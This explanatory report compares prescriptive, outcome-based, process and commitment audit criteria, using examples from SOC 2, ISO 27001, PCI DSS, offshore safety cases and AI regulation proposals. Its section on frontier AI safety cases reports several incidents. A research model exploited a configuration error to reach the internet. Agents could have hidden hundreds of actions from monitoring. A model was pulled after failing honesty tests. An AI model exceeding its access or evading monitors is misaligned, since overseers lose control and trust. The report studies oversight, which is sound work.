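# Outcome-based and prescriptive audit standards, and what an audit of self-selected controls can assure

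## What an audit criterion is and the ways to write one

In an audit, someone independent of a firm examines it on behalf of people who cannot do so themselves, such as bank depositors, shoppers who pay by card and the neighbours of a chemical plant. These people depend on the firm's controls, meaning any technical or organisational measures it uses to prevent, detect or limit harm. The auditor compares what the firm does with a benchmark, called the audit criterion, and reports a conclusion. Assurance is the justified confidence that this conclusion gives to outsiders.

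Standard-setters can write the benchmark in two main ways. They can list the controls every firm must have, or state a result and let each firm choose controls to achieve it. Regulators of banks, buildings and industrial plants have tried both, and lawmakers now face the same choice for companies that develop artificial intelligence. A clean report means something different in each case because the auditor has checked different things.

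### The parties and the level of assurance

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets the international rules for audits of anything other than past financial accounts. It calls such an audit an assurance engagement. Every engagement has at least three parties: the responsible party, the intended users of the report, and the auditor. Suppose an auditor examines how a company that runs payroll for other businesses protects the data on its servers. The payroll company is the responsible party, and its clients, who have given it their employees' salary and bank details, are the intended users. The subject matter is the protection of the data, and the criterion is the benchmark for judging that protection.

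An audit also involves someone who measures the subject matter against the criterion and someone who commissions the audit. Often the audited firm does both, and the auditor then checks the firm's self-assessment. The IAASB calls this an attestation engagement. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) applies the same distinction to AI, where an auditor may test an algorithm directly or review test results that the developer submits. According to the paper, testing directly guards better against rubber-stamping, while reviewing the developer's evidence is more efficient in large audits of firms with internal audit teams.

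Auditors also work at two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion that the controls met the criterion. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement. The confidence that limited assurance gives users can range from just "clearly more than inconsequential", in the IAASB's phrase, to just short of reasonable assurance. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, since auditors test samples and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

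According to the IAASB, a criterion that is unsuitable for reasonable assurance is also unsuitable for limited assurance, so the lower level of assurance does not justify a looser criterion.

### What makes a criterion suitable

The IAASB illustrates the need for criteria with customer satisfaction. One firm might count the complaints that it resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, and another might count repeat purchases within three months. Both are measuring the same thing, and they may well get different answers. Without a stated benchmark, a reader cannot tell what the auditor's conclusion means. ISAE 3000 therefore requires criteria with five characteristics:

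- Relevance: the result helps the users of the report to make decisions.
- Completeness: the result omits no factor that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions.
- Reliability: different auditors, in similar circumstances, would reach reasonably consistent results.
- Neutrality: the result is free from bias.
- Understandability: the users can follow the result.

Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify as audit criteria. Brown (2026), who audits algorithms, gives the example of a hiring system in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*. An auditor cannot audit the claim that the system is fair, but can audit the claim that its selection rates across demographic groups are balanced within a defined tolerance, measured by a method set out in a named standard.

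In practice, the suitability test excludes fewer criteria than this list suggests. Absent signs to the contrary, the IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable if they come from law or regulation, or if they come from recognised expert bodies that follow a transparent process and are relevant to what the users need to know. An auditor who uses a well-known standard will therefore seldom have to defend it. Criteria that a firm or its auditor wrote for a particular engagement face closer scrutiny, and according to Brown, most criteria for AI today are of this kind. Whatever the source of the criteria, the IAASB considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users chose them or helped to choose them.

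### Whether a control worked and whether it was enough

Suppose the payroll company reviews every three months who has access to salary data, and removes anyone who no longer needs it. The auditor asks for the year's reviews and finds four, each with a date, a signature and a list of removals, which shows that the control operated. An assessor would look for roughly the same evidence under the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024), the rulebook for firms that handle payment-card data. It requires a quarterly activity to have taken place at least four times in the past year, at intervals of no more than 90 to 92 days.

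This evidence doesn't show whether a quarterly review is enough. An employee who leaves the day after a review could keep access to everyone's salary for almost three months, and the auditor's file would contain the same evidence.

A control's operating effectiveness is whether it worked as described throughout the period, and its sufficiency of design is whether it would achieve the required end state if it worked as described. Auditors have established methods for testing operation, such as sampling records, reading configuration files and watching people do the task. Assessing sufficiency requires a judgement about threats, and often about events that have not happened. Raising the level of assurance does not close this gap, because an auditor can be very sure that four reviews took place without knowing whether they were enough to achieve the end state.

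Somebody has to decide whether a control is enough, though, and the kinds of criterion differ mainly in who that is.

### Four kinds of criterion

A prescriptive criterion names a control that the firm must have. The standard sets in advance what is enough for every firm, so the auditor has to establish only that the control exists and works. Such criteria tend to be reliable and understandable, because two competent auditors who look at the same server will rarely disagree about whether a setting is on. They are weaker on relevance and completeness. Users want to know whether their data is safe, but the audit shows only whether the required controls exist and work. If the standard lacks a control for some risk, the audit will not reveal the omission.

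An outcome-based criterion names the end state and lets the firm choose its controls. The auditor then has to judge those controls, including whether they are sufficient. Such a criterion is strong on relevance because it addresses what users care about, but weaker on reliability, to a degree that depends on its wording. Auditors can check an end state such as "no more than four hours' downtime a year" as easily as any rule. "Protected against attack" is much harder to check because it concerns attacks that may not have happened yet, and two auditors may picture different attackers.

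A process criterion requires the firm to assess its risks, plan controls and review them, but does not prescribe the controls or the result. The firm decides what is enough, and the auditor checks that it followed the steps. Auditors will tend to agree on whether a risk assessment exists and whether managers approved it. The findings are less relevant, though, because an organisation can have excellent documentation and still deploy a hiring model with biased outputs, as Brown points out, and an audit of its management system will not catch that.

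The fourth kind has no settled name, so this report calls it a commitment criterion. The auditor checks the firm's conduct against what the firm itself has published or promised in a contract, privacy notice or safety policy. Such criteria are hard to keep neutral because the firm writes them and has the most to gain from a clean report. It can make the audit easier to pass by promising little. The criteria are also less complete, because the audit doesn't cover anything the firm left out of its promises. Defenders of these criteria argue that users can read the promises and take their business elsewhere if they find them too weak. That argument works for a corporate client with a legal department, but less well for people who never had a contract with the firm.

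### How SOC 2 and ISO 27001 mix them

Few standards use only one kind of criterion. PCI DSS is mostly prescriptive, but when it requires a firm to do something "periodically", the firm sets the interval through its own risk analysis and must show that the interval is appropriate. Two other well-known information security schemes mix the kinds more thoroughly.

SOC 2 is a report that service companies such as the payroll firm commission for their clients. An independent accountant writes it, using the Trust Services Criteria of the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and a firm can have one or more of these five categories examined. A set of common criteria applies to all five, and security has no additional criteria. Many of the common criteria restate the 17 principles of a general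 framework for internal control by COSO, a committee of American professional bodies, on matters such as risk assessment and monitoring. The rest deal with access to systems, daily operations, changes to software, and risks from suppliers and disruptions.

Under each criterion, the AICPA lists "points of focus" that describe what a firm might do to meet it. These are not requirements. Auditors need not assess whether the firm has addressed each point, and management may adapt or replace any of them. The accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023) confirms that, under the AICPA's 2022 revision, a firm can still satisfy a criterion without a control for every point. Colby (2023) explains in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* that the revision changed only the points of focus, not the criteria. For instance, the new points on access encourage firms to consider contractors' and vendors' accounts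 as well as employees', according to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022). The AICPA can therefore update its advice without changing what a firm must satisfy.

DeKock (2023), an accountant whose firm specialises in SOC 2 reports, writes in *What Controls are Required for SOC 2 Reports?* that there are "absolutely no control requirements" for them. But he adds that clients expect written policies, access management, staff training and monitoring for vulnerabilities, and that these expectations bring most companies to a similar level. Market pressure therefore partly substitutes for a list of mandatory controls, at least where clients know what to expect.

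The report comes in two types. A type 1 report gives the accountant's opinion on whether the controls are suitably designed. A type 2 report adds an opinion on whether they operated effectively over a period, and describes each test and its result. Both types therefore formally cover whether the design is sufficient, so the important question is which end state the accountant judges it against.

In a letter to the American securities regulator, AICPA (2022) called the Trust Services Criteria "outcome-based". The label fits only in part, because the criteria on risk assessment and monitoring would ordinarily be read as process criteria. Many others end with the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 audit, those objectives are the firm's commitments to its customers and its system requirements, which specify how the system must function to honour those commitments and comply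 with relevant laws and any industry guidelines. Where a relevant law exists, it sets a minimum. Otherwise the firm largely chooses the outcome it is audited against. The AICPA states explicitly that the availability objective sets no minimum level of performance, so a payroll company that promises its clients 99.9 per cent uptime and a rival that promises 95 per cent can both earn a clean report.

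ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, requires a firm to assess its risks and determine the controls it needs. The firm must then compare its selection with the reference controls in Annex A, of which the 2022 edition has 93, to check that it has not overlooked anything. It records the outcome in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary, the reasons for including them and whether it has implemented them. The firm must also justify leaving out any Annex A control. For example, a company can leave out secure coding if it writes no software, or the control on physical perimeters if it has no premises.

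A firm under ISO 27001 may omit almost any listed control, but it must record the omission in its Statement of Applicability and give a reason, which the certification auditor will read. SOC 2 does not require this for points of focus. The quality of the Statement depends on the risk assessment behind it. If the firm rated a risk as negligible, its justification for omitting the matching control will look sound even if the rating was wrong. A client needs the Statement to learn of the omissions, because the certificate doesn't list them. ISO has since published a counterpart for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, and certification under it also covers a management system.

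### One password requirement written three ways

PCI DSS is unusual in printing two versions of most of its requirements side by side. Under the "defined approach", the firm follows the rule as written. Under the "customized approach", it may use other controls if they meet an objective printed beside the rule. A firm can use both approaches, even for a single requirement, by following the rule on one system and meeting the objective with other controls on another. Some requirements have no printed objective, and the customized approach can't be used for those. The PCI Security Standards Council intends the customized approach for firms with mature risk management, and expects their controls to give at least as much security as the rule would.

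A third route, easily confused with the customised approach, is the "compensating control". A firm that cannot follow a rule because of a legitimate, documented constraint may use one in the rule's place while staying within the defined approach. The customised approach, by contrast, is open to a firm that could follow the rule but prefers not to. The PCI Security Standards Council acknowledges in *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* that people often misunderstand both options.

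Requirement 8.3.6, as reproduced on the unofficial site WithPCI, requires passwords used to authenticate users to have at least 12 characters, or eight if the system cannot handle 12, and to contain both letters and digits. The objective listed beside the rule is that an attacker must be unable to verify a guessed password "by either an online or offline brute force attack". An online attacker tries guesses at the login page, while an offline attacker has already stolen the file of scrambled passwords and can test guesses against it as fast as his own machines allow.

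Suppose the payroll company also handles card payments. Under the rule, it presents its configuration settings to the assessor. The assessor checks a sample that includes every type of operating system in use, to see whether the minimum password length is 12 characters and whether the system requires both letters and digits. The assessor does not judge whether 12 is enough, because the Council sets the minimum. The Council has changed it before, and until 31 March 2025 it was seven.

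A password can satisfy the rule without meeting the objective. A random password of 12 lower-case letters and digits is one of 36¹², or about 4.7 × 10¹⁸, possibilities. At an assumed 100 billion guesses a second, an offline attacker would need about a year and a half to try them all, compared with 28 seconds for eight characters. Those figures hold only for random passwords, and people do not choose at random. "Password1234" satisfies the rule because it has 12 characters and includes letters and digits, but it would be among the first guesses of any competent attacker. Checking new passwords against a list of bad ones would stop it, but 8.3.6 includes that check only as a suggestion under good practice.

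A company can also fail the rule and still arguably meet the objective. Suppose the company keeps eight-character passwords, locks an account after a few wrong attempts, and scrambles the stored passwords with a secret key that never leaves a tamper-resistant device. The passwords are too short for the rule, assuming the company's systems could handle 12 characters. But the lockout defeats online guessing, and without the key, a thief who has the password file cannot test a single guess against it, so the company has a good claim to meet the objective. It would have to document that claim, and WithPCI's *Appendix D Customized Approach* lists a controls matrix and evidence for each customised control among the required documents. The assessor would then have to devise tests for those controls. Unlike the rule, the objective also leaves open how much computing power and patience the attacker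 has.

The nearest SOC 2 criterion, CC6.1, is broader than either version. It requires the firm to have security software, infrastructure and architectures that control access to protected information and guard it against security events, again "to meet the entity's objectives". The March 2020 edition has ten points of focus under CC6.1. One is that the firm identifies and authenticates users before they reach information assets, but none mentions password length or requires passwords.

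For CC6.1, the payroll company could therefore present its eight-character passwords with a lockout and a secret key, 12-character passwords alone, or physical security keys instead of passwords. The accountant would judge each arrangement against what the company had promised. If its contract with clients requires two-factor login, passwords alone will not be enough, however long they are. If the contract only requires the company to restrict access to authorised staff, even a weak password such as "Password1234" might pass, unless the accountant asks what passwords the staff have chosen.

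## The case for fixing the result and letting firms choose the controls

The payroll company that kept eight-character passwords broke the card industry's rule but still had good reason to claim it was keeping attackers out. Supporters of outcome-based criteria think such cases are common and a firm is usually better able than the standard-setter to choose its controls.

### Why the firm should choose

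A company that has run an oil platform for ten years has the drawings, the maintenance log and staff who know which pump leaks. An official who drafts rules for every platform has none of these and has to rely on assumptions about what a platform is like.

Platforms also differ from one another, but under the old British regime, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *SAFETY MANAGEMENT CHANGING IN U.K. NORTH SEA* (1991), inspectors enforced one rigid set of regulations on all installations. A uniform list makes some operators pay for controls against hazards they don't have and misses hazards that only a few have. The omissions matter more for assurance because an audit against the list will not reveal them.

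A list of required controls also changes who answers for safety. A firm that has installed everything on it can say it did its duty, and if a disaster follows, the fault seems to lie with whoever wrote the list. OE Digital, a trade publication for the offshore industry, warns that an operator can comply with the letter of prescriptive rules and do nothing more. It also reports an industry survey in which 76 per cent of respondents thought goal-setting regulation did most to improve safety. Goal-setting also gives the respondents' employers more freedom, so the survey is better evidence of the industry's preferences than of how well goal-setting works.

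Detailed lists of controls are also hard to keep current when a field changes quickly. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that the key risks of AI are still speculative and poorly understood, and that research on them could easily take decades to mature. Anyone who writes a detailed list for AI today has to guess which controls matter, and the guess binds every firm until someone amends it. Lists become outdated in slower fields too. The card industry, for example, kept its seven-character password minimum until 2025.

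All this shows that the rule-writer is badly placed to choose the controls. The argument also assumes, though its supporters say so less often, that an outsider who could not have written a good list of controls can recognise a good set when the firm explains it. That isn't far-fetched, since people can often check a proof they could not have found, and a competent engineer can spot the weak point in someone else's design. But if the assumption is false, an outcome-based audit gives outsiders little more than the firm's own opinion of itself. Britain's offshore oil industry has relied on this assumption since the early 1990s.

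### Piper Alpha and the move from rules to goals

On 6 July 1988, gas exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform operated by Occidental. The fires that followed destroyed the platform, and 167 men died. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, held a public inquiry that sat for 180 days, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, presented its findings to Parliament on 12 November 1990 (Hansard, 1990).

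Cullen traced the disaster to failures of communication and weak management. Occidental had a permit-to-work system, written authorisations that should tell each shift which equipment is out of action for repair, but it had already broken down in an earlier accident, for which Occidental was fined. Wakeham told Parliament that his department's investigation had identified possible failings in the system as a factor in the disaster. Government inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found deficiencies, but Cullen thought the regime put too little emphasis on auditing how Occidental managed safety.

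Cullen made 106 recommendations. The main one would require each operator to assess the hazards of its own installation and present the result to the regulator as a safety case. The case would cover the company's safety management, its control of major hazards, and the crew's refuge and escape routes. A new installation could not start work until the regulator had accepted its case. The operator would then audit itself regularly, and the regulator would review those audits. New regulations would mostly set goals, though Cullen expected some detailed rules to remain necessary. Pape (1992) told a conference of chemical engineers that operators would have to meet broad performance goals without being told how.

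The government accepted the recommendations, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) took over as regulator. According to the HSE, the safety-case regulations took effect on 31 May 1993. Operators finished putting the regime in place in November 1995 (Baily, 1996, *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*).

Piper Alpha is less clear evidence against prescriptive rules than its use as the standard example suggests. In the same debate Frank Dobson, speaking for the opposition, said that the energy department had employed eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations at the time of the disaster. He quoted Cullen's description of the inspectors as "inadequately trained, guided and led". Wakeham answered that the number of inspectors had doubled since 1980, to 60, and that Cullen had not questioned the effectiveness of inspection in its own terms.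 If Dobson was right, the rules that failed in 1988 were barely enforced, and nobody can know how they would have worked with enough inspectors. The reform then changed the criteria, the regulator and the duties of management within a few years, so it is hard to credit any later improvement in safety to the switch from rules to goals alone.

### What a safety case contains

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument starts with a top-level claim and breaks it into smaller claims until each can be supported with evidence such as a test result, a calculation or a record.

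Take the refuge on an oil platform. This was a sore point in the inquiry, since Cullen found that fewer of the men in Piper Alpha's accommodation might have died if someone had told them to get out by any means they could. Suppose an operator claims that everyone on board can survive a major fire until they have left the platform. Its argument might rest on four smaller claims:

- Everyone can reach the refuge within 15 minutes.
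- The walls will withstand the fire for two hours.
- The air inside will stay breathable for the same two hours.
- The crew can evacuate within an hour of reaching the refuge.

On those figures the crew needs 75 minutes, and the refuge gives them 45 minutes to spare. The evidence consists of timed drills, a furnace test of the wall panels, a smoke-leakage test and trial launches of the lifeboats.

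The assessor can accept all these records as genuine and still reject the case. The drills may have taken place in daylight and calm weather. The furnace test may have simulated an ordinary fire, although a jet of burning gas heats steel much faster. Smoke might keep the crew from the lifeboats. These doubts are all about whether the evidence supports the claim, which is how the assessor judges sufficiency of design. Confidence in the whole case is also lower than confidence in each claim. If the assessor is 95 per cent confident in each of the four claims, and the claims are independent, the confidence that all of them hold is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent.

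An ordinary outcome-based criterion specifies only the result a firm must achieve. A safety case also requires the firm to explain in writing why the controls it chose will achieve that result, which gives the auditor reasoning to challenge.

### Arguments written to confirm safety

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that supports that claim and give less thought to what would refute it. She would have engineers try to show how the system could be unsafe. She also complains that the literature on safety cases is mostly about how to write them, with very little on whether they prevent accidents.

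One example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 men on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, and Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review (2009), concluded that a careful one would have found the fire hazard and prevented the loss. Instead, the people responsible assumed that an aircraft with about 30 years of service must be safe, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to document that belief. The independent adviser approved the work without reading the reports.

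The Nimrod Review did not recommend abandoning safety cases, however. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename them "risk cases", make them much shorter, and have people who know the aircraft write them instead of outside contractors. His findings mostly count against safety cases that no sceptical person reads, since a critical reader could easily have noticed how thin the work was. A prescriptive list would not necessarily have done better, because people who already assume the aircraft is safe can tick boxes just as uncritically.

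A safety case can also include Leveson's remedy. A regulator can require a section on how the system could fail, or the firm can pay somebody to look for flaws in the draft. This partly answers the charge of confirmation bias, but not her complaint that few people have tested whether safety cases work.

Even a determined critic depends on what the firm's own staff will disclose. According to an article in The Independent, offshore employers often retaliated against workers who raised safety issues, marking them "not required back". If such workers keep quiet, the evidence in the safety case will make the platform look safer than it is. *Offshore Safety Management Systems*, an academic study, calls the post-Cullen regulations a major step in the right direction but lists management behaviour, poor communication and the difficulty of quantifying risk among their remaining problems.

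### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI has proposed safety cases for the training of AI models, well before any customer uses them. In September 2026 it paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because every new level of capability brings new complexity.

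An earlier paper, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), similarly suggested that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and that a safety case is one way to do so.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, details the guidelines. The case must cover the training methods meant to stop the model from picking up unwanted behaviour, the sandbox that contains it, and the monitoring while it runs. A colleague outside the group that wrote the case then looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately in a dissent report, and the training team must respond. This is close to what Leveson asked for. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check whether the case is sound.

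Some of the guidelines are plain rules. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run must pause automatically. OpenAI must also keep unalterable records of what its agents did. The company wants to argue for safety as a whole, but it has still found some controls worth fixing in advance, much as Cullen expected for the North Sea.

Unlike in the North Sea, where the regulator accepts or rejects the safety case, the vetoes here belong to executives of the company that wants the training run. They may well use them. OpenAI showed some willingness to stop when, in the same week, it dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had done badly in tests of honesty and of staying within its instructions. But an outsider cannot count on this. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* covers the departure of David Robinson,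 who wrote the safety reports for those launches. He blames the company's culture of sprinting from one launch to the next more than any missing rule. His complaint counts against lists of required controls, which cannot make people careful, but also against safety cases written in a hurry.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, three days after it published the guidelines. It also reports that, in a pilot review, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. A safety case that relied on monitoring before that review would therefore have been flawed. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its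 production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had already introduced, with a safety review before a model moves to each new stage. OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors that month. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that monitors could detect any reasoning about subversion. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will publish its conclusions, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. This gives readers much more than a self-assessment usually does, though Zvi thinks the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

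The same blogger, Zvi, writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the guidelines are far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully implements them, but he does not think that all of them together would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is "the enumeration pattern", presumably the habit of listing the risks one can think of and treating the list as complete. If so, a safety case can have the same fault that its supporters find in prescriptive standards.

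### An outcome-based framework for cybersecurity

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has tried to guide assessors in more detail without giving them a checklist. Its Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF) grew out of a European directive on the security of essential services such as energy and water. According to an early version of the framework, the directive required operators to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures and required regulators to be able to assess the results. Measures that are proportionate for a national electricity grid may be excessive for a small water company, so a single list of controls is hard to reconcile with the law.

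NCSC's *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0* sets out the aims of its design. The framework should stay focused on outcomes and discourage tick-box assessment. It should have a common core that suits every sector, with room for additions, and let regulators set different target levels for different organisations. The NCSC advises but does not regulate, and each regulator decides whether and how to use the framework.

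NCSC's *Cyber Assessment Framework v3.2* has four objectives and 14 principles that specify what an organisation has to achieve. Below them are more specific "contributing outcomes", each with a table of indicators of good practice. In the NHS version, one of these outcomes is an effective process for managing risk. An organisation is rated "not achieved" on it if it shows any one sign of failure in the table, such as risk assessments that don't rest on clearly defined assumptions about threats. For a rating of "partially achieved" or "achieved", every statement in the relevant column must be true. The NHS expects its organisations to reach only "partially achieved" on this outcome, so the regulator has chosen the result as well as how to describe it.

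Organisations may depart from the table, which keeps the requirement that every statement be true from becoming a checklist. UK government guidance for its own departments says that the indicators are not exhaustive, and that an organisation may rely on other good practice or compensating controls if it explains them to the reviewer. The UK government's *GovAssure detailed contributing outcome summary guidance* also calls for a written summary of up to 1,500 words for each outcome, supported by evidence. The reviewer may then upgrade or downgrade the status the department claimed.

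This amounts to a small safety case for each outcome, with the claimed status as the claim, the summary as the argument and the department's records as the evidence. The indicators give both sides a common starting point, which should make two reviewers more likely to agree than if they had only the phrase "protected against attack". The risk is that departments and reviewers treat the indicators as a checklist, which they were not meant to be. Following the table is quicker for both sides than defending a departure from it, and it also suits a department that wants a predictable result. Even so, independent reviews under the framework have reported serious gaps in departments' defences.

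### Licensed private verifiers

If a government lacks the staff to judge all these arguments, it could license private firms to do so. Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic proposed this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that legislatures can decide how much risk the public should bear but lack the specialist knowledge to turn that decision into technical requirements. The government would therefore set the outcomes and license private regulators, and each AI company would have to buy services from one of them. The regulators would compete to find better ways of achieving those outcomes.

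Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, has a similar plan, and California's SB 813 draws on the same idea. *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, by the policy analyst Scholl, describes Fathom's plan before criticising it. Developers can choose to have a licensed "independent verification organisation" certify that they meet the government's outcome-based standards, and those certified get partial protection from liability. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, hopes this will "insulate the facts" from politics.

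Scholl expects the verifiers to compete on speed and cost. His main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if an analyst refused a package the top rating, the bank could go to an agency that would give it. The agencies had government certification too. A strict agency would have lost business at once, whereas the penalty for lax ratings came years later and never threatened a firm's survival. He thinks AI could turn out worse, because a building's buyer usually wants it to meet a strict fire code, while some AI customers may see a lenient verifier as a sign that the developer concentrates on features. Much of the harm would fall on people other than the customers.

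Proponents answer that a verifier can lose its licence, and with it the whole business, if it fails to secure the outcomes set by the government. In Hadfield and Clark's version, the private regulator can also penalise the developer, a power that Fathom's version lacks, according to Scholl. Verifiers are then supposed to be free to compete on speed and price, provided that the systems they certify are safe enough.

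Whether this works depends on how soon the government notices a bad verifier. If it waits for a catastrophe, a careless verifier could collect fees for years. The government could catch leniency much sooner by retesting a sample of certified systems itself, but it licensed private firms because it lacked the expertise to do this. It would perhaps need less expertise for retesting, since checking one system in twenty takes fewer people than checking all of them. Another remedy is to assign verifiers to developers at random, so that developers can't choose a lenient one. Scholl objects that this removes the competition that was supposed to drive better methods. The objection is fair against the proposal as presented, but a government that cares more about honest verdicts than about innovation among verifiers might accept the trade.

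### Starting with principles and moving towards rules

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) defend letting developers choose their own controls, but only for now. They contrast principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with rules, such as a duty to test models for dangerous capabilities using a specified protocol. Rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles cost more to enforce, but they adapt better and suit a regulator who does not yet know which behaviour would serve the goal. Most requirements fall between the two, and the right level of detail can vary by requirement.

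They recommend that governments start mainly with principles, have regulators and third parties watch closely how developers comply, and urgently build up the regulators' capacity. Some requirements could be rules from the start, and most of the regime should probably become more rule-based over time. In the chapter, they apply their framework to nine safety practices, including model evaluations, the security of model weights and the labelling of AI-generated material. For each practice, they consider the most specific form the requirement should take and who should specify it.

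Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind their recommendations and say that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if these fail. They assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, which makes close oversight essential, but also that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, which makes it difficult. They reconcile the two by assuming that regulators are better at assessing whether a company's practices are adequate than at setting detailed rules. This is again the premise about recognising good controls, and if it is wrong, principles under weak oversight leave developers to judge their own compliance. The premise is at least more plausible for a regulator with good staff, which explains why they treat regulatory capacity as urgent.

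Karnofsky would accept even looser commitments at first. He compares AI companies' early safety commitments, which are often vague and thinly justified, to the first version of a product, which a company releases so that it can find the problems and improve it. He would rather have critics ask how often a company revises its commitments than attack their lack of rigour. This may be a sensible way to develop good practice, but it is much less help to someone who wants assurance today, because an auditor learns very little by confirming that a company kept a vague commitment.

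*From Principles to Rules* proposes the reverse of what happened in the North Sea, where a mature industry went from rules to goals. The two approaches can be consistent because they address different problems. Offshore operators knew their hazards and differed widely from one another, and Cullen thought they should have to show that their own platforms were safe. In frontier AI, nobody knows enough yet to write the rules. If that ignorance is the main reason for letting developers choose their controls, their freedom to choose should be reduced, requirement by requirement, as people learn which controls work. But if the main reason is that developers' systems differ, turning the principles into rules would bring back the uniform list that Cullen wanted to get rid of.

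## The case for prescribing the controls

Defenders of the uniform list that Cullen wanted to get rid of argue from the needs of people who rely on audit reports. A retailer with 300 suppliers cannot send an engineer to each one, so it collects their reports and needs to know what a clean report means without studying how each supplier has arranged its security.

### What a named control offers the reader

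Two competent assessors should agree on whether a company meets the card industry's 12-character password rule. If two payroll companies pass, their clients know that both have met the same minimum and can then compare prices. If the standard required only that systems be "protected against attack", clients would know only that each company had satisfied an auditor, perhaps with very different controls.

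A fixed rule also leaves the firm less to bargain over. The firm usually pays its auditor and knows its own systems far better than the auditor does. An auditor who must judge whether a lockout makes up for short passwords can give way in good faith, because the firm's engineers can answer the doubts he raises. If the rule requires 12 characters and the system accepts eight, they can't persuade him that it complies. Scholl worries that private verifiers will compete on leniency. They have less room to do so if they have little discretion, though they can still compete by looking less carefully.

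The argument that firms know their own plant best applies well to an oil company with a staff of engineers. But a payroll bureau with ten employees may have nobody who can work out which attackers to expect and what would stop them. Under an outcome-based standard, it will probably buy a template from a consultant, which amounts to a prescriptive list that no public body has reviewed. With a published list, the bureau would at least know what to do. The PCI Security Standards Council seems to recognise this difference between firms, since it intends its customised approach for those with mature risk management.

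Rules are also easier to enforce than objectives. After a data theft, a regulator can fine a company for breaking a password rule with little more than a record of the setting. To punish it for missing an objective, the regulator has to show that the company's controls as a whole were inadequate at the time, against company experts who will argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. Firms know this in advance, so a rule should deter them more. However, a clear rule also protects a firm that followed it and had data stolen anyway, which is why supporters of goal-setting object to lists of controls.

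All these advantages depend on the assessor looking at the right systems. A firm that can't dispute the password rule may still try to keep its oldest server out of scope. For years, makers of security products had similar freedom to limit what was examined, and they also largely decided what the examiners would test for.

### Common Criteria and the vendors' own targets

The Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating products such as firewalls and operating systems. European and American schemes merged to form it around 1998, according to GovLoop's *Common Criteria What Some Vendors Don't Tell You*. In the United States, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) runs it. The National Security Agency and the standards institute NIST founded NIAP in 1997, and accredited laboratories evaluate the products, according to *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by Congress's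 audit office, GAO.

Each evaluation rests on a security target, a document in which the vendor specifies which part of the product the laboratory will examine, in which configuration, and what security functions that part has. The vendor can take the wording from a common catalogue of requirements in 11 classes, including audit, cryptography and user identification. But the catalogue does not amount to a single standard of security, or even a single approach, as Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) warned. The laboratory therefore checks the product against what the vendor chose to claim for it, which makes a security target much like a commitment criterion.

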